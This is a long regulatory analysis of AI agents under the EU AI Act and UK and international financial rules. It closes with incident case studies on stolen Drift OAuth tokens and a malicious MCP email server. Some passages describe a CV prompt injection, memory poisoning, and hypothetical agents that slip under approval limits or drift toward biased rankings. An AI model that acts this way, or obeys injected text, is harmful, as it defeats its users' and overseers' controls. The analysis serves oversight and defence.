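The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation. Most of its detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or safety components of such products. The others have a purpose listed in Annex III, which names specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The Act places few requirements on other systems. If an agent deals directly with people, its provider must generally ensure they know it is an AI system.

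General-purpose AI models, such as the language models inside most agents, fall under separate rules that depend on the model's capability. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the European Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk. The Commission's official FAQ answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in such a designation.

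On the same page, the Commission says that agents are not a separate category and that the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover them. But it says only that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that this raised questions about whether agents always qualify. The doubt probably matters little in practice. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. An agent that reads an invoice and pays it clearly fits this definition.

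Purpose is the harder part to determine. A credit-scoring program has one job, but an agent with a mailbox, a calendar and a folder of documents can book a meeting and then rank job applicants, with no change to its software. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because somebody could use them for a listed purpose.

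Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this definition to products with many uses. If the provider presents a product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. For example, a provider can't rely on terms of service that exclude ranking CVs if its sales brochure shows the agent doing so.

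This closes an obvious loophole, but it stretches the Act's wording. The Act distinguishes the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the draft guidelines partly use what was foreseeable to determine what the provider intended. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting choice for companies that sell general-purpose agents. They can restrict the permitted uses in the contract and the software, or build the agent to the strictest standard that any foreseeable use would require. A software restriction, such as blocking connections to recruitment systems, would be better evidence of the provider's intention than a contract clause that customers never read.

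### From scheduling interviews to ranking applicants

Suppose the furniture shop is in Ireland and needs two delivery drivers in January 2028, when the duties for Annex III systems will already apply. It rents an agent that a software supplier markets for scheduling meetings. The manager chooses twelve applicants, and the agent emails them, compares calendars and books the interviews.

Recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III, but the Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. Three other exemptions cover preparatory tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, and checks for patterns in past decisions. The European Commission's draft gives interview scheduling as an example of a procedural task, even if the software also arranges a sign language interpreter. The supplier must document why the exemption applies, while the shop using the software has very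 little to do.

In February, 180 people apply for an office job. The manager gives the agent access to the applications and asks it for the ten best. This task makes the agent high-risk. No exemption is available because the agent is profiling people, which means using personal data to assess matters such as their likely performance at work. The agent is still high-risk if the manager reads the list and makes the final decision, because under the draft human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and doesn't exempt them from that class.

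What the supplier said about the agent largely determines who has to meet the new duties. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of an AI system if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the supplier clearly limited the agent to scheduling, the shop becomes the provider when it uses the agent for ranking. Few furniture shops could manage the steps required before such use: a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

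The original supplier normally has to help a new provider with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. In that case, the shop has all the duties but no right to the documents it would need to meet them.

| Situation | Class | Provider | The shop's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books interviews with applicants the manager chose | Exempt | Supplier | Deployer with few duties |
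| The supplier limited the agent to scheduling, and the shop uses it for ranking | High-risk | Shop | Provider and deployer |
| The supplier sold the agent for any office task, and the shop uses it for ranking | Probably high-risk from the start | Supplier | Deployer of a high-risk system |

The supplier might try to avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work between three agents. One could extract each applicant's experience from the CV, another could score it out of 100, and the third could invite everyone who scores above 70. The draft guidelines, which explicitly mention agentic systems, rule this out. If linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission will assess them as a single system, even if one of them would be exempt alone. A scheduling agent that only receives names from the manager could remain exempt, because it is separate from the ranking and does not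 influence it.

### Requirements for the hiring agent

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test the result. A provider that assessed only the ranking would miss the risk from the mailbox, through which the agent could reject 170 people before anyone had read its list. But Article 9 doesn't mention tools or require least privilege. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, which would fill much of this gap. They also report that the draft European standard for this article requires providers to consider the system's autonomy, which should make them decide which actions need human involvement.

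Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An applicant might add white text to her CV that tells the agent to rank her first. The Act doesn't use the term prompt injection, but it requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their output, and its examples include inputs designed to make a model err. Article 15 covers memory less directly. It uses "data poisoning" to refer to training data, so a false note in the agent's memory comes only under the general duty to resist outside interference. Systems that continue to learn must also limit feedback loops. The hiring agent could create one if it stored its own shortlists and later used them as examples of good applicants.

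The Act requires an "appropriate" level of security but gives no figure. This cannot reasonably mean that no attack ever succeeds, since every model in the competition that CAISI analysed failed at least once. Limiting the agent's access is therefore important, and the draft cybersecurity standard may require it. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft gives the example of an email agent that needs to read messages but not to send or delete them, and it identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. This is close to the principle of least privilege, though the draft could still change.

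Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records should help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For most systems, the Act doesn't list what each record must contain, so the log doesn't have to name the agent, the person it acted for or the tool it called. If an agent used a manager's password and appeared in the log only under her name, a market surveillance authority could argue that the log is useless for monitoring. That argument would rely on the article's purpose, because the text doesn't require an agent to have its own identity.

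Providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short to trace an old false note in an agent's memory to its source.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise the hiring agent be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The oversight needed depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The Act doesn't require approval before every action or a review of the agent's plan, so for some tasks it may be enough for a person to monitor the agent and intervene when necessary. The Act also doesn't limit how many decisions one person may supervise, although approvers often become less careful as requests accumulate.

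Nannini and colleagues propose a method for deciding when the agent should ask the manager. Each action would belong to a type of decision, a business process and a field of work, and would inherit their risk ratings. Software would then combine these ratings with current information, such as the model's confidence. Rejecting an applicant would always carry a high rating because it belongs to recruitment, and an unusual CV could raise it further. This would direct the manager's attention to the difficult cases. But a model can be confident and wrong, so the fixed ratings are a safer basis for the decision than the current information.

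### Suppliers, deployers and the model

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the tools and services built into it, so that the provider gets the information and access it needs to comply. If the hiring agent uses a commercial MCP server to search a database of professional licences, the server's supplier would have to explain how it works. This duty doesn't cover tools published under free and open-source licences, so an agent could depend on an open-source server whose developer has no duty to the provider under this article. The Act also doesn't set out how a provider could sign an agreement in advance with the owner of a tool that the agent finds by itself.

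Article 26 sets out the shop's main duties as a deployer. The shop must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to a trained person with the authority to act, and monitor the agent. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must inform the provider and suspend use. It must also tell applicants that it is using the agent in decisions about them. Input data the shop controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative, a requirement that could be read to cover notes in the agent's memory. Data protection law adds further duties for those notes.

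Article 26 is weak on permissions. If the provider's instructions cover how to read the rankings but not access rights, the shop can connect the agent through an administrator's account and still be following the instructions. An attacker who takes over the agent can then read every employee's file. A good provider would specify the permissions, and Article 9 should lead it to do so, but the Act has no direct rule on permissions.

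Article 55 applies to the developer of a model, and only if the model poses systemic risk. It requires the developer to test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. According to the European Commission, the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 for general-purpose models adds considerations about autonomy and agentic use.

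These tests cannot replace tests of the complete hiring agent, because the model's developer doesn't know which tools and memory the supplier will add. Nguyen and colleagues found that the software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed.

A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model seldom takes on the duties of a model developer. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Connecting a model to a bank account requires no training, so turning a chatbot into an agent in this way creates no new duties under the rules on models. Any new duties have to come from the rules on systems.

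### When a change is a substantial modification

The supplier will probably keep changing the hiring agent after its conformity assessment. A change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the agent's intended purpose. The provider then needs a new conformity assessment. If the shop makes such a change and the agent remains high-risk, the shop becomes the provider.

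The Act has no rule specifically about new tools, so the answer depends on what the tool does. The next table applies the definition to four changes.

| Change to the hiring agent | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The supplier adds a second calendar service | Not substantial if the ranking and the agent's access to data stay the same |
| The shop adds a tool that searches applicants' social media | Probably substantial unless the supplier planned for it, because the agent now judges people on new data |
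| The supplier replaces the language model | Depends on whether the assessment planned for replacements and the new model still meets the requirements |
| The agent begins to use notes about earlier rejections | Unclear |

The last case is the most difficult. Suppose the manager turns down three applicants with career breaks, and the agent notes this. By summer it ranks everyone with a career break lower, which could disadvantage women in particular, even though nobody has installed anything and the model is the same.

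For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The supplier could state that the agent may remember the manager's preferred interview times but not her reasons for rejecting people. The exemption would then not cover the new treatment of career breaks.

It is less clear whether altered behaviour without new software counts as a "change to an AI system". On a narrow reading it doesn't, because the program and model have not changed. A wider reading would include it, because the assessment was about how the system performs. The wider reading fits better with Article 12, under which logs should help to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. A provider already knows about its own updates, so the logs are probably meant to reveal other changes, although these could also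 be changes made by a customer. The Act's definition of an AI system also mentions adaptiveness after deployment, and Nannini and colleagues argue that this includes the accumulation of memory.

They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This is right about a provider that cannot tell whether its agent has changed, but the Act doesn't require a full explanation of every change. The supplier could give the agent the same 200 invented applications every week, with its current memory in place, and compare the rankings. It would notice that applicants with career breaks were falling in the rankings even if it couldn't find the note in memory that caused this, and could then clear the memory or suspend the agent.

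It is also unclear who is responsible when an agent connects to new tools by itself, because Article 25 assigns duties to companies and people who modify a system, not to software. Responsibility would presumably fall on whoever allowed the agent to make new connections, which could be the supplier through its default settings or the shop through its permissions. Limiting the agent to a list of approved tools avoids most of this uncertainty, because somebody has to decide on each addition and can check it against the original assessment.

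High-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier that adds tools to an older agent every month may not keep that exemption for long.

### The timetable and the missing standards

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the amendment has been in force since 27 July. It mainly postponed the high-risk duties and simplified some procedures, leaving the core requirements unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the following dates.

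| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including transparency, and enforcement of the rules that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans that the Omnibus added |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

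The provider of the hiring agent has until December 2027 to comply, and the provider of an agent for medical devices has until August 2028. Anyone who offers an agent that talks to customers must already comply with the transparency rules.

One reason for the delay is that the harmonised standards are late. These are European technical standards that turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply, so they could answer many of the questions about tools and memory that the articles leave open. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

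It is uncertain how fully the standards will cover agents. Nannini and colleagues relied on the drafts as they stood in January 2026, but most were confidential, so they describe the drafts' general scope and infer the rest from the Act. They report that OWASP's list of agent risks came too late to be used in drafting the cybersecurity standard. They also cite the Future Society, which concluded in a report that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The draft standard on risk management alone received more than 400 requests for reconsideration.

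Official guidance is at a similar stage. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission intended to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation and should help clarify who becomes a provider. The Commission still calls its views on agents in general "only preliminary". It may develop a strategy for the risks of agents if necessary, and has invited bids for technical work on evaluating their safety and security.

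### Does the law need a category for agents?

Nannini and colleagues make a good case that the AI Act doesn't need a category for agents. They see the omission as deliberate, because a legal definition based on today's software would soon need amending. The same combination of model and tools can be used to summarise a meeting or reject a job applicant, and it is reasonable for the law to be stricter about the second use. The Act's requirements can also adapt to agents without naming them. For example, oversight has to match the system's level of autonomy, and security has to address attacks on the system as it actually works.

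Osmond and Jego think the Act misunderstands the technology. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so its developer cannot foresee them all, yet the Act relies on an intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. They also object to the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", because they think what matters is whether the model runs in a loop with tools, which a sliding scale cannot capture. They argue that the roles of provider and deployer do not fit a company that takes an open model, builds a loop around it and connects it to a live database.

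The criticism about purpose is weaker than it looks. The Act defines the intended purpose as a use, and a supplier can know that its agent will rank applicants without knowing which files the agent will open first. Article 9 requires suppliers to identify foreseeable risks, which don't have to be individual steps. Any supplier can foresee that some applicants will try a prompt injection, even if nobody can predict its exact wording. The criticism is stronger for an agent that can choose from hundreds of tools, since tests before launch can cover only a small share of the possible combinations.

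The phrase about autonomy in the Act's definition of an AI system does less harm than critics suggest. The definition has to cover many kinds of AI, and a model that calls tools in a loop meets it. A sharper distinction would still be useful, because the definition covers both a spam filter and an agent that can delete the whole mailbox.

The Act's text resolves the example about roles fairly clearly. The company that builds the loop has developed an AI system and put it into service for its own use, so it is both the system's provider and its deployer. The open model's developer is responsible only for the model. The roles are much harder to apply when agents from several companies interact and cause harm that none of them would have caused alone.

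Writing a better definition is not easy either. Osmond and Jego's own proposal describes an agentic system as one that operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". If a law used this wording, a supplier could argue that an agent without guardrails, or one that ignored them, was not an agentic system.

The invoice agent is a stronger argument against the Act than any of these. Its purpose is not listed in Annex III, so Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 do not apply, regardless of how much money it can move or how few people watch it. Nannini and colleagues are right that an agent's class depends on its field of use, but the Act therefore has no high-risk category for dangerous access itself. It imposes far more duties for an agent that ranks applicants and cannot send email than for one that can empty the company's account.

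Other laws fill part of this gap. Nannini and colleagues point out that data protection law applies to an accounting agent that handles personal data, and that EU payments law can apply if the agent connects to payment systems. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas and for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A general rule for agents with access to bank accounts would probably need new legislation.

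Such a rule could depend on what an agent can do, such as make payments or delete records without approval. This would be closer to IMDA's idea of an action-space than to a definition of an agent, and it would cover the invoice agent whatever its architecture. The threshold would be hard to set, because almost any agent that can send email can do something irreversible. If all such agents became high-risk, the furniture shop would need a conformity assessment for an agent that emails customers their delivery dates.

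## Financial regulators and agents that move money

Financial regulators already have rules that depend on what a business does with other people's money, whatever software it uses. In the UK, a company generally needs authorisation to provide payment services or give investment advice, even if an AI agent does the work. The FCA explained what this means for agents in a statement on 24 November 2026, which relies on its existing powers.

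### Which actions may need authorisation

The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The Paypers lists five activities that may need authorisation. The table applies them to an app whose agent helps a customer with her savings.

| What the agent does | Activity that may need authorisation |
|---|---|
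| Collects her balances from three banks | Information services |
| Shows her an advertisement for an investment fund | Financial promotion |
| Recommends that fund because of her age and income | Financial advice |
| Finds her a loan for a new boiler | Credit broking |
| Transfers £1,000 to another bank | Payment services |

One model could do all five, so the company behind the app can't tell from the model whether it needs authorisation. The FCA looks at what the agent does, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. The answer can also change after launch, and adding a single payment tool could be enough to change it. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an app that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that bring it within regulation.

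The boundary between information and advice is less clear. In October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that tools giving general information without an individual recommendation are currently outside regulation. Legal 500 reports that he thinks this boundary may eventually have to move, but considers that a question for society and Parliament. An agent's memory makes the boundary harder to apply. If a customer asks for good places to put £5,000, a list of products is probably information. If the agent remembers that she is 58 and wants to retire at 60, and orders the list accordingly, it may be giving advice. The FCA acknowledges that such questions can be complex when a language model relies on personal context.

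The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and advice, backed by operational safeguards. A disclaimer may help a customer who reads a recommendation before acting on it, but it comes too late if her agent has already moved the money.

### Autonomy, controls and stress

Authorised firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations" (FCA, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine).

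Agents can put banks under stress even when they work properly. Suppose a bank raises its savings rate, and within ten minutes 40,000 agents each move £5,000 there. Every transfer is within its limit and every customer earns more interest, but other banks have lost £200 million in deposits. A firm that tested its agent with one customer at a time would miss this risk. The FCA tells firms to consider the resilience of their commercial partners' systems as well as their own.

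The Consumer Duty, an existing FCA rule, requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. It could cover an agent that follows its instructions but still serves the customer badly, for example by seeking a few pence of extra interest and leaving her too little money for the gas bill.

Agents that move money by themselves still seem uncommon at financial firms. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The results describe only the firms that took part. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. For example, if a fixed cap blocks an agent's attempt to transfer a customer's entire savings,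 nobody loses money, but another firm that uses the same model without a cap could learn of the risk from a report.

### When the customer brings her own agent

A bank may also receive instructions from an agent that it did not choose and cannot inspect. The FCA wants firms to work out how they will know they are dealing with an agent, what consents are in place, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider what liabilities they take on by accepting an agent's payment instructions, or payments from a digital wallet it controls.

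These questions are difficult because the UK does not currently define agent identity, as the Mills Review points out. In the review, Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the FCA, examined how AI could change retail finance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review calls for verifiable identities for both the customer and the agent, and for limited authority that the customer can withdraw. It also warns that companies are developing their own verification standards, which may not work together. Tokens of the kind NIST discusses could carry the limits, but a bank would first have to recognise the tokens.

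Freshfields (2026), another law firm, notes that the review recommends neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform. But the FCA plans to develop a framework for agentic finance with industry, other regulators and AI companies. The framework would cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

In separate guidance, the FCA tells consumers they can approve each transaction or let an agent work within preset limits, and advises them to check what protection they have if a transaction goes wrong. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator has also outlined good and poor practice for firms and presents clear limits on agents as a way to protect consumers.

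GoCardless, a payment company, has tried one such arrangement under the FCA's supervision. Its *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a chat in which an agent answers a donor's questions about a charity and prepares a Direct Debit. The donor then confirms the payment in a GoCardless checkout inside the chat. The company launched this with Trussell, a community of food banks, in September 2026.

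This design limits what the agent can do, because the donor approves the amount and schedule in the payment company's software. She can cancel at any time, and the Direct Debit Guarantee protects her. But a savings agent that decides every week how much to move needs much wider authority than one that sets up a fixed donation. GoCardless concludes that payments directly between bank accounts suit agents best, but it sells such payments, and a trial with one charity is limited evidence.

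### Transaction thresholds

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, has given the most specific international advice on when an agent should ask for approval. It published its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June. In its announcement, the FSB (2026) invited comments until 22 July and said it did not intend the twelve practices as an international standard. It calls them a "menu" for financial institutions, ranging from board strategy to supplier risks. The tenth practice is human oversight.

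The Financial Stability Board's draft recommended limits on what agents can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The board was concerned that an agent could depart from a firm's intentions before staff could notice or intervene.

An approval threshold for each transaction doesn't limit the total an agent can move. Suppose a customer has £12,000 in savings and must approve any transfer above £1,000. A faulty agent could empty the account in thirteen transfers, none above £950, without her approval. With a daily limit of £1,000, emptying the account would take twelve days, possibly before a customer who checks it monthly noticed. With a monthly limit of £1,000, she would lose at most £2,000 before she noticed, even if the fault began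 just before a new month. However, she would have to approve more of the transfers she wants.

A sensible threshold would also depend on the recipient, because £900 is easier to recover from the customer's own account than from a stranger's.

The final version, published on 15 October, allows for this. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now wants clear, risk-based triggers for human approval and regards more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report, adds that the level of oversight should reflect the importance and risk of the use, the autonomy and complexity of the system, and how well people can explain its workings. These criteria are better than an amount alone but harder to turn into a rule that software can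 apply.

More triggers mean more requests for people to read, and the FSB acknowledged in its draft that staff cannot continuously monitor agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight* interprets the draft as encouraging banks to use AI for some of this monitoring. An AI monitor could help with the volume of requests, provided it does not share the agent's weaknesses.

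### Agents as "synthetic employees"

The June draft also suggested that firms could adapt their human resources controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". The comparison has some practical value because companies already know how to give new staff limited access, assign them a manager and close their accounts when they leave, and agents need the same controls.

In its response to the consultation, JPMorgan Chase accepted that some controls would resemble those for employees but objected to the label. It wanted firms to focus on identifying each agent, tracing its actions and knowing who had approved, configured or supervised it.

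The FSB dropped the idea from the final version and instead said firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts. A manager who has watched an employee handle payments well for six months has some reason to trust her with larger ones, but the same record is much weaker evidence about an agent if its supplier changed the model last week. An agent also can't be disciplined or fined, so comparing it to an employee could obscure which person is answerable for it.

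### Other regulators

The FCA also belongs to the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the ICO, the competition authority (CMA) and the communications regulator Ofcom. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, published on 31 March 2026, is a foresight paper and does not set policy, but it recommends clear thresholds for human approval. All four regulators agree that existing law applies to agents. Ashurst, a law firm, gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data on a streaming platform, which could involve all four regulators at once.

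The DRCF points out that a company may design its agent to serve the company's own interests, perhaps because of an undisclosed partnership. Transaction limits don't address this problem, because the savings agent could favour banks that pay the app a commission while keeping each transfer within the customer's limits. She would need to know about the commission to judge the agent's choices. The DRCF also observes that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, so a user may find it hard to follow what happened. The DRCF's members have since published a statement on personal AI agents, which The Paypers mentions in its report on the FCA.

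Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, has published *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper on agents and cyber security, with a Cambridge-based initiative. The paper is not regulatory guidance, and the DFSA states that it creates no requirements. It examines resilience under four headings: speed, reach, authority and trust. Authority includes whether a firm controls the intended outcome as well as the permitted actions. Trust concerns recovery after a failure. For example, if an agent stops after three of five planned transfers, staff need reliable records before they restart it, or it may repeat the first three.

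In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, told them in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a system for supervising the people associated with it, and Rule 4511 requires it to keep its records. A firm whose AI agent trades for customers would therefore need someone to supervise that trading, and could not rely on a supplier to keep the records if the supplier deletes them after a month.

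### An agent that moves a customer's savings

Suppose the customer with £12,000 in savings uses an authorised app to earn more interest, but wants to keep £3,000 for a new boiler. The app's agent can instruct her bank. A careful arrangement would specify the following.

| Element | The savings agent |
|---|---|
| Consent | The customer lets the agent move her savings for six months and can withdraw this at any time |
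| Permitted action | Transfers to instant-access accounts in her own name |
| Limit | At least £3,000 stays where it is, and she approves any transfer above £2,000 |
| Record | Her consent, the agent's identity, each request, and the bank's decision |
| Firm responsible | The app company for the agent, and the bank for its own handling of the payments |
| Remedy | Reversal or refund where possible, compensation for other losses, and a route for complaints |

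One morning the customer's agent makes five transfers of £2,000. Each is small enough to go ahead without her approval, but the fifth leaves only £2,000 in the account, below her £3,000 minimum. The bank had no way to enforce that minimum if it appeared only in the app's instructions to the model. If the app had sent it to the bank with her consent, the bank's software could have refused the fifth transfer.

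UK payment law generally entitles customers to a refund of payments they did not authorise. She could argue that the fifth transfer was unauthorised because it broke the condition. The bank could reply that she had authorised the app, which sent a valid instruction. The record matters because it shows what she agreed to and how much of that the bank knew.

In this case the £2,000 is in another account in her name, so she can probably get it back. But if the boiler fails before then and she pays by credit card, she might owe £40 in interest. Returning the £2,000 wouldn't cover the interest, so she would have to claim it separately.

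The agent could also do badly without breaking any limit. Suppose it makes only four transfers and puts £8,000 into an account that pays 4.5% for a month and 1% afterwards, when another account paid 4% all year. She would have earned about £103 after a year instead of £320. No payment was unauthorised, so a right to a refund wouldn't help her. She would have to complain that the app gave her a poor service, misled her or breached the Consumer Duty.

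If the firm rejects her complaint, she can normally take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes between consumers and authorised firms. She may not have that option if the company behind the app never obtained authorisation because it wrongly assumed it was only a technology provider.

### Responsibility stays with the firm

The FCA says that an authorised firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build an agent or buy it. The DRCF similarly writes that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's legal responsibility. A firm therefore can't defend itself by blaming the agent or its supplier. The FCA knows which firm to investigate, and the firm has a reason to demand proper limits on an agent before buying it.

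*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested it was more important for firms to retain this kind of overall accountability than to have people approve individual actions. The number of dangerous commands people approved in Anthropic's test gives that view some support. But accountability works mostly by making firms careful beforehand and penalising them afterwards. It can't stop the fifth transfer, so firms still need limits that can.

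Responsibility to a regulator is also different from liability to a customer. The FCA could fine the app company without the customer receiving her £40. Foveal Risk Advisory, a consultancy, made a similar criticism of the draft in its response to the FSB's consultation. It argued that the practice on human oversight covered how institutions monitor their own agents but not what happens to a consumer's payment rights when an agent acts. It asked the FSB to list liability for unauthorised agent actions as a separate risk. Listing it would have drawn attention to the problem, but only binding rules could guarantee a refund.

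The principle is harder to apply when "the firm" could mean several companies. Both the app company and the bank are authorised here, and each could say that the other should have enforced the £3,000 minimum. When the customer uses her own assistant, the bank is responsible for its own checks but didn't deploy the agent that made the mistake.

### When three companies contributed to the loss

Suppose three companies contributed to the fifth transfer. The model provider released an update that made its model worse at following conditions. The platform that runs the agent summarised the model's input and left out the £3,000 minimum. The app company, which deployed the agent, relied on instructions instead of setting a minimum in software.

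If the error would not have happened without all three faults, each company can truthfully say that the others could have prevented it. Asking what would have happened without a particular fault doesn't show how to divide the cost, because the answer is the same for all three. The app company may well owe the customer compensation, but how much it can recover from the other two depends on its contracts, the general law and what it can prove.

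Establishing responsibility requires records from all three companies. The app company would need to know which version of the model was running, what the summary contained and which permissions applied. The DRCF accepts that limited transparency and cascading errors can make it harder to establish who is responsible in systems with several agents, and suggests mapping those systems. A map made before the loss would at least show who holds each log. The contracts should require suppliers to keep the logs and hand them over.

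The contracts may also leave most of the cost with one company. If the same error costs 5,000 customers an average of £200 each, the total is £1 million. Suppose the model provider's contract caps its liability at £60,000 and the platform's at £40,000. The app company would bear at least £900,000, even if the model provider's update was the main cause. If the app company went bankrupt, customers would recover little from it.

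There are still good reasons to make the app company answer to the customer first, because it chose the task, it could have set the minimum in software whatever model it used, and she can't be expected to investigate its suppliers. The case for making it bear the whole cost is much weaker, because a small company may be unable to inspect a large provider's model or negotiate a higher cap, and a provider that pays very little has less reason to test its updates carefully.

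The DFSA paper suggests why this could matter beyond one app. Firms with different direct suppliers may depend on the same underlying models without realising it. A faulty update to one of these models could then cause losses at dozens of firms on the same day. Each firm would be responsible to its own customers while trying to recover money from the same model provider.

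## Five incidents set against the classifications

In August 2025, hackers used access tokens stolen from the software supplier Salesloft to take data from many of its customers. That theft and four other incidents show how well the classifications describe real failures. Four of the five each centre on one control point: identity, tools, memory or planning. The fifth is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

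The five incidents chosen here each have a detailed account from someone who was involved or investigated. Many other incidents probably have no such account, so these five cannot show how common each fault is. Public collections of incidents have a similar weakness, and OWASP states that its roundup for early 2026 is not meant to be exhaustive.

### Identity: the Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is a Salesloft product that runs AI chatbots on companies' websites. It connects to a company's account at Salesforce, a service for managing customer records, through OAuth tokens like those the invoice agent uses. Google's researchers found that hackers used stolen Drift tokens to enter these accounts from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. They told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. According to the cloud security company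 Wiz, the hackers also got into a small number of Google mailboxes through Drift's email connection.

The harm was the loss of large amounts of corporate data. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Google found the theft did not involve any flaw in Salesforce's platform. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine. The hackers could use them without tricking the chatbot, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the theft.

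Nothing checked that whoever presented a token was really Drift. Tying each token to a private key could have provided that check, unless the hackers had stolen the key too. Short-lived access tokens would have helped less, because the hackers also had refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens. A limit on bulk downloads might have reduced the loss, since a chatbot that records one enquiry at a time has little reason to copy thousands of customer records.

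On 20 August, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. As Krebs on Security notes, the alert did not mention that the tokens had been stolen. A customer could have taken it for routine maintenance and not checked for data theft until Google published its warning six days later. The companies revoked the tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Official bodies, including the UAE Cyber Security Council, also issued warnings.

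### Tools: an email server with a hidden copy

In September 2025, the security company Koi found malicious code in postmark-mcp, an MCP server that lets agents send email through the Postmark service. Its publisher had copied Postmark's public code and released it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. The first fifteen versions worked normally, but the next one sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package.

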